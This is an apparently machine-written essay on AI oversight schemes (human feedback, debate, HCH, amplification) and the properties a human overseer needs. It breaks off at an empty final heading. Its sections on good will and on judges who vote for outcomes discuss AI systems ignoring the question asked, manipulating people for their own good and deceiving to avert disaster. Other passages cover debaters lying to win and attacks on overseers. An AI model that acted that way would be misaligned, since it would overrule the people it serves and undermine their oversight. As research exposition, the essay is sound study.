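# What a human overseer must be like for an AI question-answerer to be aligned, and how real people fall short

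## How an AI question-answerer comes to depend on a person

A question-answerer is an AI system meant to give true and useful answers to people's questions. The questions range from small ones, such as whether to interview a particular job applicant, to large ones, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The system is aligned if it reliably gives true and useful answers, even when the person asking could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Many proposals for building such a system give a central role to a human overseer, who rates answers, decides which side won an argument, or supplies the behaviour that the system imitates. The system's safety therefore depends on what the overseer is like.

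Developers need an overseer to provide a training signal, which marks the system's answers as good or bad while it learns. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or say whether a car drove well. Neither is good enough for economic policy or the design of a transit system, because no program can score the answer, one person cannot take in enough to judge it, and evidence about how a transit system performs in the long run arrives ten years late. Developers then tend to use a proxy such as user satisfaction, but a system that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

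Automatic checks have spread since 2018. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how, in mathematics and coding, a program can often compare an answer with a known solution, and developers train on the result. For open-ended tasks, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verification gap", which developers increasingly fill with rubrics, explicit lists of criteria that a second language model applies to each answer. A person still has to decide what belongs on the list or check a list that a model wrote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that training in areas like creative writing and experiment design still relies on expert labels, ratings by other models, or both. It also reports that attempts to repair the model ratings often bring back human experts to design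 rubrics and select data.

### Schemes in which a person judges

The best-known scheme is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training from human feedback for short. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, treats it as the core around which today's wider set of finishing techniques for language models grew. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the steps. A language model produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a query $x$, and a person picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model $r$, which gives every answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

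$$P(\text{the person prefers } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by a point, the chance that the person prefers it is about 73%. In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference and the language model learns to sound confident.

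Researchers often study this situation experimentally through consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer to a judge and has no opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use it as a stand-in for the signal from human feedback. In the older form of consultancy, the experimenter assigns the answer, so the consultant argues for a false one about half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends whatever answer it reached itself. Elasky and colleagues consider this the cleaner comparison because the consultant never has to argue for an answer it would not have endorsed. Open consultancy is also harder for other oversight schemes to outperform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that debate's known wins over consultancy were against assigned consultants, and that as of mid-2025 no published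 test with human judges and a modern frontier model had shown any oversight scheme doing better than open consultancy.

Debate adds the missing opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define it as a game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
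5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, then swings back when Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge has to recognise that expedited passports settle the matter, but doesn't need to have known about them beforehand or to hear every consideration for and against both places. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play once. This assumes that in such a game "it is harder to lie than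 to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether that holds in a given setting.

### Schemes in which a system consults a person

The other family starts from imitation. A system that copies a careful person should be about as trustworthy as that person, but it will also be about as limited. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the amplification and the debate proposals, suggested a way past this limit. In his thought experiment, a human named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise specification then available of a person's enlightened judgement.

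The transit question shows how this could achieve more than Hugh can alone. Hugh asks one copy which design is more useful, another which costs more, and a third what could go wrong. The copy working on cost asks others to find comparable projects and to estimate maintenance. Nobody in the tree does more than a modest amount of work, and Hugh weighs the results, which takes value judgements as well as facts.

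Christiano hoped that practical versions of HCH would be as capable as the machine learning they are built on and would still reflect the human's judgement, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He did not claim to know that both are possible together. A more guarded Hugh, who declines odd questions and distrusts clever subanswers, makes the process safer but less capable.

Amplification uses training to approximate an endless tree of people, which nobody could run in practice. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of an AI system X, and they run four processes at the same time. In the first, the human answers a question by asking X subquestions and combining its answers, while the developer records every decision. In the second, a model called H′ learns to predict those decisions. In the third, H′ takes the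 human's place and works through many more questions with X. In the fourth, X learns to give in one step the answers that H′ and X produced together. At first X answers at random, so the human has to work out the answers without its help. Once X has learned the simplest answers, the human can use them to build slightly harder ones, which X then learns in turn, and the answers it is trained on keep getting harder. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for the version in which the system simply copies the human working with these assistants.

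The 2018 experiments showed that the loop can be stable. On five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph of 64 points, X learned almost as fast as it did from correct labels. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) identifies the difficulty of splitting up complex tasks as the method's main obstacle. Current systems avoid this difficulty by having the model split the tasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), for example, trains agents to hand sub-tasks to new instances of themselves. This produces a tree shaped like HCH but without Hugh, so a safety argument that relies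 on Hugh's prudence does not apply to it.

A system that imitates a person inherits that person's mistakes, and rewarding a system according to a person's verdicts also pushes it to find mistakes that the person has not yet had occasion to make. The two families overlap somewhat, because a developer can also use an amplified human as a source of reward.

### The human as an oracle

A little notation makes it possible to treat these schemes together. Let X now stand for the set of questions and Y for the set of answers. The human oracle is a function

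$$H: X \to \Delta Y$$

where ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. Given a question, H yields a spread of possible answers, because the same person may reply differently on Tuesday than on Monday. "Oracle" comes from complexity theory, where it means a black box that a computation may query; it does not imply that the box is right.

Let M be a procedure that puts many questions to H and combines the replies, and let M(H) be that procedure run with this particular human. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes M as a plan or set of instructions in natural language, where each query to the oracle is a question for human judgement. For HCH, M is the whole tree of consultations. For debate, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it, M lays out every possible argument and counterargument and calls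 a judge at the end of every line of argument. For plain human feedback, we can think of M as a much shallower procedure that compares the candidate answers and keeps the one H likes best.

Running M usually takes far too much work. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some large limit. With a limit of 2<sup>40</sup>, the obvious M queries H about each of roughly a trillion numbers and adds up the replies. In a debate, Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If she is lying about the whole, she must be lying about one of the halves, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after forty rounds a single number remains for H to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves more generally that, in its model, a constant amount of human judgement is enough to verify any computation that runs in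 polynomial time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the saving by how many bits of the transcript the judge has to inspect. The saving makes H's mistakes more serious, because a wrong reply that would shift the full count by only one can decide the winner of a debate, and a dishonest debater will try to steer towards such a reply.

The case for trusting a question-answerer that depends on a person can now take a common form:

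1. The overseer has a certain property P.
2. If the overseer has P, then M(H) gives true answers.
3. Training yields a system whose answers match those of M(H).

Therefore the system's answers are true. Buhl and colleagues argue by way of M because nobody can check the system's answers directly. If anyone could, the overseer would be unnecessary. The third premise concerns machine learning, and it can fail if training stalls, if the system holds back during training, or if neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument. The first two premises concern people and are the subject here.

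A stronger P makes the second premise easier to defend but the first less likely to be true. If P is "never makes a mistake", the second premise is comparatively easy to defend, but the first is plainly false. If P is "is a literate adult", the first premise is safe but the second is hopeless. A useful P has to be weak enough that real people have it and strong enough to support the second premise.

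### Random and systematic error

Any realistic P has to allow for mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose two overseers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Ana's mistakes are random, so each time she answers a question, she has an independent 70% chance of being right. Ben's are systematic. He is always right on seven out of ten kinds of question and always wrong on the other three.

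If we ask each of them every question eleven times and take the majority answer, Ana's accuracy rises from 70% to about 92%, and with 101 repetitions it passes 99.99%. Ben's stays at 70% however many times we ask. In the notation above, repetition reveals which answer H(x) makes most probable. An error is random if that answer is true and systematic if it is false. When the error is systematic, repetition can lower accuracy. For example, if a person answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of eleven answers is correct only about 25% of the time.

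Training a model to imitate many noisy labels acts much like repetition. The model can become more accurate than the labels, but Irving and colleagues point out that training removes only the "unsystematic errors". Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out over training and worry about the systematic ones. The theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* similarly covers a human oracle that answers with some randomness, as long as the computation as a whole still beats guessing by a fixed margin, but leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions.

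Asking several different people helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. If one judge distrusts statistics and another trusts them too much, each has a systematic error that becomes something closer to noise in a large mixed panel. A mistake that everyone shares survives any vote. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives the relation for a panel of K judges who each err with probability ε and whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's error is

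$$\frac{1}{K}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

With eleven judges and ε = 0.3, this is about 0.02 if the judges err independently and 0.21, the same as for a single judge, if they always err together. The models in the study were closer to always erring together. The best panel of three was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

### What the right answer is when the judge cannot give it

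To say that an overseer errs, one needs a standard the overseer falls short of. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why the answer a person offers when asked directly may be the wrong one:

- People have cognitive and ethical biases, and a direct question tends to draw a quick, intuitive reply where a slower one would have been better.
- They lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and some questions call for more fields than any one person has mastered.
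- They have limited capacity to think a problem through. Designing the best transit system is too much computation for one head.
- Correctness can be local. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. One community may hold that the trustee should return at least half, and another community may not.

Irving and Askell still hold that a right answer exists in such cases. It is the answer the person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped avoid them. They call this endpoint reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy. Debate and HCH are attempts to approximate it using people as they are.

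Irving and Askell themselves point out a weakness in the definition, quoting Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If biases are part of how a person judges at all, removing them may leave no definite person to consult, or several, depending on what is removed first. People and cultures may also go on disagreeing no matter how much they reflect. In that case Irving and Askell require only that the system recognise that the question depends on a disagreement, and then either choose something acceptable to all sides or wait for people to deliberate further. They concede that waiting is not always possible, as when a car's brakes fail, but think that a safe option to do nothing usually exists where the long-term stakes are high.

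Plain questions of fact require none of this, because the right answer is the true one whether or not reflection would reach it. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety argument to technical research questions, exclude those that involve value judgements, and define honesty as giving correct answers. Experimenters likewise test judges on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. They can't check a judge's answers against reflective equilibrium in this way, so the evidence about human overseers is much better for factual questions than for moral ones.

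### The overseer as an organisation

Hugh is a convenient fiction. Buhl and colleagues allow H to be an average over several judges or a sample from them, and suggest improving it with better tools and better-chosen people. In one picture of HCH, the human is a hired worker who follows a manual on how to split up questions, while the safety researchers who wrote the manual monitor the work. Any good sense the process has then comes partly from the manual, as do some of its faults. Every worker who follows the manual repeats its mistakes, whereas a single worker's own mistakes may be random.

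Most of the judgements also come from a model of the human. The reward model in human feedback, H′ in amplification and the simulated judge in a large debate all stand in for people whose time is too expensive. How faithfully they do so belongs with the third premise, about training. What they have to be faithful to is H, the whole arrangement of people, instructions, tools and votes, and that is where property P has to be found. The candidates for P are these:

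| Property of the overseer | Schemes that lean on it most | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Good will, and willingness to answer the question asked | HCH, amplification | Every copy in the tree repeats the ill will or the evasion |
| Safe behaviour on strange and hostile questions | HCH, amplification, debate | One bad input can spoil every answer that depends on it |
| A judgement that truth sways more than falsehood | Debate | The better liar wins, and training rewards lying |
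| Independence from the system | Human feedback, consultancy | The judge hands the system's own opinion back to it |
| Enough attention and time | Human feedback, debate | First impressions take the place of checking |
| Enough knowledge | Human feedback, consultancy | Believable answers pass for true ones |
| Few errors on the questions that actually arise | Debate | A few wrong judgements decide the outcome |

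## Good will, and willingness to answer the question that was asked

Suppose a city asks Hugh, the human in HCH, which of two transit designs will cost less to run. Hugh may be kind and honest and wish the city well, but still not share its residents' priorities. If he has cycled all his life, for example, he may give less weight to parking than they do. Even if he shares their priorities, he may not answer the question about running costs if he thinks the city should spend the money on hospitals. Good will may even make him less likely to stick to the question, as a reformer who loves the city may be more tempted to change the subject than a bored accountant with no interest in it.

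Words like "aligned" and "trustworthy" combine good values, shared values and sticking to the task. Anyone making a safety argument has to distinguish them, because strengthening one can weaken another. For example, the more Hugh cares about the world, the more reason he has to ignore a trivial question.

### A good person with a vast staff

The simplest argument for trusting HCH is that we can choose a person who would not deliberately mislead us. HCH does what that person would do, so it will not mislead us either. It will also make an honest effort, give its answer and stop, because a competent person would.

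The weak point is "would do", which leaves out the circumstances. With a trillion dollars to spend, someone might do things they would never do otherwise. We can hope to carry over Hugh's values to HCH, meaning the things he wants for their own sake. But his plans also depend on what he can bring about, and he can bring about far more at the top of an endless tree of assistants than at a desk. He will still dislike deceiving people, but he may do it to prevent a disaster when there is no time to persuade them honestly. The tree helps him foresee disasters and work out which message would avert them.

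A rough inequality makes this clearer. Let c be the importance Hugh attaches to sticking to the question. Let B be the extra good he expects from the best other message he could send instead. Hugh abandons the question when

$$B > c$$

When Hugh works at a desk, B is nearly always tiny, so even a weak respect for the task is enough, and an employer who watched him for years would see him always answer. Adding assistants raises B, because they find better messages and predict their effects, but it doesn't raise c. Hugh's record shows only that c is larger than the small values of B he has met so far.

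### The capital of France

Suppose, in a deliberately contrived case, that H is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that the output "42" will save the world and any other output will doom it. A person with good values outputs "42", and so does an HCH that imitates this person correctly. The asker does not learn the capital of France, even though the values are good, the imitation is correct, and no hostile input has corrupted anyone. A system that replied "Paris" and let the world end would have done its task perfectly, but few people would call it aligned.

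Task adherence means making a good attempt at the assigned task, while alignment in this sense means doing what the human would want. The two conflict whenever the human would not want the system to do the task. An aligned HCH responds to text with text, and it answers the question only if Hugh thinks answering is the best use of the response. So if property P in the common form of the safety argument is "has good values", it is too weak to show that M(H) gives true answers to the questions people ask it.

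Nobody expects to meet the "42" case, but people often ask the wrong question. Suppose a correct answer to the city's question would do some good, and an answer to the best question HCH can think of would do a thousand times as much. HCH could try to answer both, but there may be a hundred thousand better questions than the city's. The city could reasonably ask HCH what to ask next, but HCH would then supply both the questions and the answers, making it harder to tell whether anything had gone wrong. If a well-meaning system would sometimes manipulate people for their own good, catching a system manipulating people does not prove that it means harm.

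Defenders of HCH can reply that it need not be the final system. Researchers would first use it to help design a better one, and for that they only need a meek assistant that works on whatever they ask, including questions a wiser person would have skipped. They would have to think hard about what to ask, but they could accept that more easily than a system that acts on its own view of the good.

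Meekness is sensible to want, but imitation does not produce it. The argument for trusting HCH was that it does what Hugh would do. A meek HCH would sometimes do something else, and in those cases the argument no longer applies.

A manual that tells Hugh to answer the question and do nothing else helps somewhat. A model trained on his work will learn to follow the manual in situations like the ones it has seen. But if Hugh never had a strong reason to set the manual aside during training, the model could learn either to always follow it or to follow it unless something much more important comes up, since both policies fit his behaviour equally well. The second policy is not clearly a mistake, because a decent person should sometimes overrule fixed instructions.

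Developers could also reject any output that is not an attempt to answer the question. This would make it harder for H to depart from the task, but it would not reduce H's desire to do so. In the contrived case, an H who is not allowed to write "42" will look for another way to convey the number, perhaps in a remark about Paris bus routes.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. Someone checking a proof or looking for a bug rarely has a world-saving message to send instead, so for such work Hugh's professional habits are fair evidence that he will stay on task. But the research that HCH is meant to help with could lead to much more powerful AI. A system that can foresee those consequences could quickly go from having no reason to leave the task to having an obvious one, even if they are years away. For that research, developers need evidence that Hugh would stay on task when the stakes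 are high, which his ordinary career cannot provide.

### Whose values the overseer carries

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano concedes that HCH is "a pretty problematic model" of a person's enlightened judgement. A million copies of Hugh would notice more considerations than he would alone, but would weigh them the same way he does. If Hugh cares less about noise than the residents do, so does every copy, and for the residents this works like a systematic error.

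Values also affect answers to questions that look purely factual. Hugh may ask a copy what could go wrong with the second design. A copy that does not think of noise as a harm will not mention it, so Hugh will not get to weigh it.

A more varied panel of overseers would catch some of these omissions, though the majority's values would still decide a vote. Developers could tell the overseer to decline political questions, but people need help with moral and political problems as well as with engineering. Task adherence is more useful. If the overseer reports running costs, travel times and noise levels separately, the city can do the weighing itself, and it matters less whether the overseer shares the city's values. The overseer's values still influence what goes into the report, but residents can read it and complain about what is missing.

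Complete agreement on values does not guarantee candour. In small organisations whose members want the same thing, people still tend to play down evidence against their own conclusions, often by reflex. Copies of Hugh would have no rival interests, but they would share this habit. A subanswer that leaves out contrary evidence looks more convincing to the copy that receives it, so copies may pass it further up the tree than a candid one.

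### A judge who votes for the best outcome

A debate judge can depart from the task in the same way. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* gives the example of a debate about "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes a practical step that would reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding his answer would be best for the world by the judge's own values. The judge's instructions are to select the response that best answers the question, which is Alice's. But a judge who cares mainly about consequences and is convinced by Bob's argument votes for Bob.

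Bob need not have lied to win, and the judge still knows that 2 + 2 = 4. Debate trains the system on which answer the judge picks as the winner, which may not be the one the judge believes is correct. Bob could begin with "4" and then add his plan, but if answers have a maximum length, the arithmetic takes up space he could use for something more valuable. The judge is in effect choosing the most beneficial message of that length, which has little to do with the question.

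Whether Bob should win depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, the judge rewards "the most true, useful information", so Bob arguably deserves to win. If the judge were told to reward only true answers to the question, a vote for Bob would break the rules, though a judge could still cast it.

One reader objected that the judge sees both answers, so they can act on Bob's plan while giving Alice the win. The reply is that the verdict also shapes future answers. Suppose someone asks when to have lunch while the building is on fire. One debater reports the fire, and the other recommends one o'clock. A judge who votes for one o'clock trains the system to answer the lunch question instead of reporting the fire. Few people would vote that way, and we might not want a powerful system to reflect the values of those who would.

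The same reader added that if rewarding non-answers is harmful overall, a rational judge will see this and refuse, so the problem arises only with judges who are irrational or open to manipulation. But a judge can accept the general rule and still think, sometimes correctly, that a particular case is an exception. The justified exceptions make the unjustified ones harder to spot, because an observer who sees a non-answer win cannot easily tell whether the judge had a good reason or was tricked.

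*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* considers several remedies:

- The developer uses the judge's verdicts only for training, discards the answers from those debates, and shows users only answers that a model of the judge has assessed. The judge can no longer vote for an answer because of what it will do once people read it, but can still vote to encourage similar answers later.
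- The developer hires a judge who believes in following rules whatever the consequences. A skilled debater may argue such a person out of it, and the system would also take on this rigidity in questions where consequences matter.
- A third AI system argues for following the rules. If a persuasive argument for this exists, strong debaters will expect it and answer the question in the first place. If none exists, the third system will usually lose.
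- The developer allows only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. In practice this mostly works, since Bob has nowhere to put his plan. But it is slow for open questions, and sometimes the only safe reply is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

The essay puts over 99% confidence on the problem existing for perfect debaters and a human judge who cares about consequences, and about 70% on there being no trivial fix and developers being unable to safely ignore the problem in practice. It predicts that answers will first clarify or extend the question and eventually ignore it. The danger begins roughly when the system becomes better than its users at saying what they should ask next. Once answers stop depending on the question, developers can no longer steer training by choosing different questions.

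A judge may feel this pull less often than the burning building example suggests. One verdict among many thousands changes a system very little, so a judge who thinks about consequences has only a weak reason to break the rules in order to influence its training. The reason is stronger when a model of the judge delivers most of the verdicts, because any exception the model learns applies to every debate it judges. Debaters have less room to argue for an exception in formats where the judge sees only one small step, with perhaps a thousand characters from each side.

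### What to tell a judge before the debaters are reliable

Even a judge who fully intends to follow the instructions needs the right ones. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that telling judges to vote for the answer they think is true trains debaters badly. Demski's example is a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two at a time. As in the prime-counting debate, the debaters should keep halving the list and challenging false totals until they reach a sum the judge can check.

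Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so the judge learns almost nothing from an unchecked total for half the list, and a debater gains little by offering one. If Bob catches Alice in a false statement, his own total may still be wrong, so an honest judge has little reason to reward him for catching her. Late in training, if Alice chooses her answer first and is nearly always right, the judge learns to believe her and discount Bob's objections, which leaves her little reason to stay honest.

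Stricter rules also have faults. If the judge accepts every statement that nobody has refuted, the debater who speaks last has an advantage. If the first debater to say something demonstrably false loses, debaters are safest saying very little, because each new claim gives the opponent something to attack.

Christiano replied with a rule that depends on how many rounds of the debate remain. When none remain, the judge makes a best guess. When N + 1 rounds remain and nobody has challenged a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could defend it in a debate of N rounds. If the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they spend the remaining rounds on it. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, the judge then decides the whole debate on that claim alone. Under Christiano's rule, a debater who gives reasons beats one who gives none, as long as the reasons go unchallenged.

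Christiano granted that the assumption is false early in training and that how much a judge should infer from it is an open research question. In practice, OpenAI's judges got a simpler instruction, to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. Christiano did not think imprecision here was holding the experiments back.

Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, defended honest verdicts and proposed handling early training separately, for instance by first training the debaters on human debates. Kosoy also preferred yes-or-no questions with sides assigned in advance, so that the judge starts with no reason to trust one side more. Demski agreed that this setup greatly reduces the problem.

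Under Christiano's rule, the judge is told to assume something that may be untrue. A conscientious judge who quietly goes back to voting on personal belief can also weaken the training signal, so task adherence has to include following the judging rule as well as keeping to the question.

### People who rate for pay

Developers often hire their overseers. In *Writeup*, a report on progress with debate, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues thank the contractors who took part in their experiments. The more common danger with a hired rater is that they care too little about the outcome.

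Imagine a rater who earns $1 per comparison. A careful comparison takes ten minutes and is right 90% of the time, while a glance takes one minute and is right 60% of the time. Care earns $6 an hour and glancing earns $60. The employer can mix in test questions with known answers and deduct a penalty for each mistake. Let q be the share of comparisons that are tests and F the penalty. Care pays better only if

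$$\frac{1-0.1\,qF}{10} > 1-0.4\,qF$$

which requires qF to be more than about $2.31. If one comparison in ten is a test, each mistake has to cost the rater over $23, and even a careful rater will make some. Paying by the hour removes the reward for haste, but it does not by itself reward care.

Test questions also work only when the employer already knows the answer, and developers need overseers most where nobody does. An employer can instead check whether raters agree with one another. But suppose three raters in ten would recognise a surprising answer as true, and the other seven would prefer a familiar falsehood. A rater paid for agreement earns more by choosing the falsehood, even after spotting the truth. This rewards raters for guessing what other people will believe, which is close to what a dishonest debater tries to exploit.

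A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. This is fast and may do well on both kinds of check, particularly if the chatbot is more accurate than the rater or if other raters use it too. The employer then believes that H is a group of people when H is largely a language model, and may mistake high agreement among raters who copied the same chatbot for a sign of quality.

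## Safe behaviour on strange and hostile questions

Hugh may be kind, diligent and willing to stick to the question, and still respond badly to a single message, such as a threat, an argument that persuades him to sabotage the work, or a moral puzzle so far from his experience that his answer is close to random. Schemes that consult a person produce more of these messages than ordinary life does. HCH may ask copies of Hugh billions of questions, including many that nobody has asked before, and in a debate the judge reads text from systems that gain by swaying the verdict.

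The overseer therefore needs to stay cooperative and sensible on every input the scheme will produce. Let B be the set of inputs on which Hugh is likely to behave badly. Nobody believes B is empty. The safety argument requires only that the scheme almost never sends Hugh anything in B, so meeting this requirement depends on the scheme as well as on Hugh. Any input in B counts as an attack, whether or not anyone designed it. Hugh's answer of "42" was not the result of an attack, because an attack damages his values or his judgement, and both were intact when he gave it.

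### People as systems tested on a narrow range of inputs

A program that finds bone tumours in one hospital's X-rays may have learned to rely on the tint of that hospital's images. It can then fail at a hospital with a different machine, a change engineers call a distributional shift. Someone who knows about the tint can also doctor an image to get the diagnosis they want, and engineers call such images adversarial examples. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety and philosophy, argues that people are probably vulnerable to both. Human judgement developed in a narrow range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect it to work far outside them.

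Suppose a game on a very powerful computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if she saves the game but never plans to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same machine? Few people would want to rely on their intuitions about this. Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

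Based on the comparison, Dai warns that even a helpful AI system could put people in unfamiliar situations by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. Dai also warns that the system could search for whatever people like most and find something closer to an addiction, or search for convincing arguments and find wrong ones.

The other danger is deliberate manipulation. A debater's rhetorical tricks are a mild form of it. Dai thinks attackers have the advantage because they can check whether the target now believes what they wanted, and developers can train a system on that signal. Defenders have no such test, because nobody knows in general how to tell manipulation from useful discussion. People could refuse all outside messages, but they would then lose the conversations that improve their values.

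Other researchers mostly accepted that bad inputs for people exist, but disagreed about how far the comparison goes. An image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it gets right, whereas human reasoning has coped with algebra, air travel and many other things our ancestors never met, and a person who feels confused can stop and think. Dai replied that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other but can both go wrong in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true. It's also unclear which to trust when they disagree. If a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people, the intuition against it is the better guide, but intuition is of little use for the creatures in the game.

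Cults and conspiracy theories show that ordinary humans can already get past both checks in some people. This is good evidence that attacks exist, but we can't infer much from it about how hard it would be to find one that works on a careful overseer.

### Why extra copies cure lapses but not attacks

Christiano imagines many copies of himself working on a problem, and supposes that each copy feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. If these lapses are independent and three copies vote, a majority would give in to the urge on only about three days in a trillion. Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification, and thinks it is probably possible as long as each copy is already fairly reliable.

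A clever argument for sabotage is different because it causes an especially dangerous systematic error. If it convinces one copy of Hugh, it will convince all ten copies who read it. Adding copies can make things worse, since a larger tree is more likely to encounter the argument, and the first copy to fall for it can pass it on in his answers. Christiano calls the problem of combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification".

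Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the share of inputs that are bad. The plan is to run the amplification loop so that each new group is harder to attack than the last. If each round multiplies the difficulty of finding an attack, a modest number of rounds could make attacks too hard to find in practice. This would still remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Developers would have to deal separately with any that training adds.

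### Splitting questions until every piece is safe

Christiano's proposed cure uses the same splitting of questions that makes HCH capable:

1. The group splits a query into simpler ones, and splits those again, until it reaches basic queries that it cannot simplify further. Let $k_0$ be the complexity of these basic queries.
2. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person.
3. Assume that $k_A > k_0$, so that all the basic queries are safe.
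4. When a query of complexity $k_A$ or more arrives, the group breaks it into pieces below $k_A$. No member ever has to look at an attack.
5. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on a member. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack.

The group also has to split up the reading of the query, or the copy at the top would see the whole attack, which might be a phrase that makes Hugh fail whenever he sees it. In Christiano's procedure, called meta-execution, the top copy receives only a label, such as "a sentence with this list of words". Other copies each see a single word and can answer questions about it, and further copies work out how the words fit together. The group can then act on the sentence's meaning without any member having read it. The copies also vary their own wording at random, so that an attacker cannot easily steer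 one of them into producing the phrase.

Arguments are harder to handle this way, because somebody eventually has to decide whether a conclusion follows. One copy can judge a single step without seeing the rest, and another can check whether the sequence of steps should have convinced anyone. But a bad argument might look convincing to the reader, to the copy who checks the reader's reasoning, and to every checker after that, in which case splitting the work further would not help. Christiano could not think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument that would fool every checker, which is mildly reassuring.

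The proposal also needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick queries at random by a mixture of methods, such as typing random letters or thinking of a question about their own life. Half the time, the person first picks some other query and then chooses one of the subqueries that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person ends up with Q, the complexity of Q is

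$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is in bits. A query that turns up about once in a thousand random picks has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit makes a query half as likely. So $k_A$ indicates how many random queries someone would have to try before finding an attack.

We can now work out when splitting makes a query simpler. Suppose that every query leads to N subqueries, and let $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ be all the queries that lead to a particular subquery Q′. The person can reach Q′ by choosing the subquery method (probability ½), starting from one of the $Q_i$, and picking Q′ from its N subqueries (probability 1/N). Therefore

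$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

A subquery Q′ is simpler than the query Q it came from if µ(Q′) > µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this whenever Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum. If N is 16, the limit is 1/32, or $2^{-5}$. Someone who sees only the subquery must then have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original query, so each of the 16 subqueries must omit about five bits of information about it.

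"When did this event happen?" passes easily because it comes up in many inquiries, such as whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. "What could go wrong with the city's second transit design, given the attached plan?" probably fails, because a reader can easily guess what the city wanted to know.

Christiano was sure this definition was not the right one and expected that researchers could find a better one. The derivation shows how splitting can reduce complexity, but not that people can split hard questions this way all the way down to $k_0$ and still answer them.

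### How simple is simple enough?

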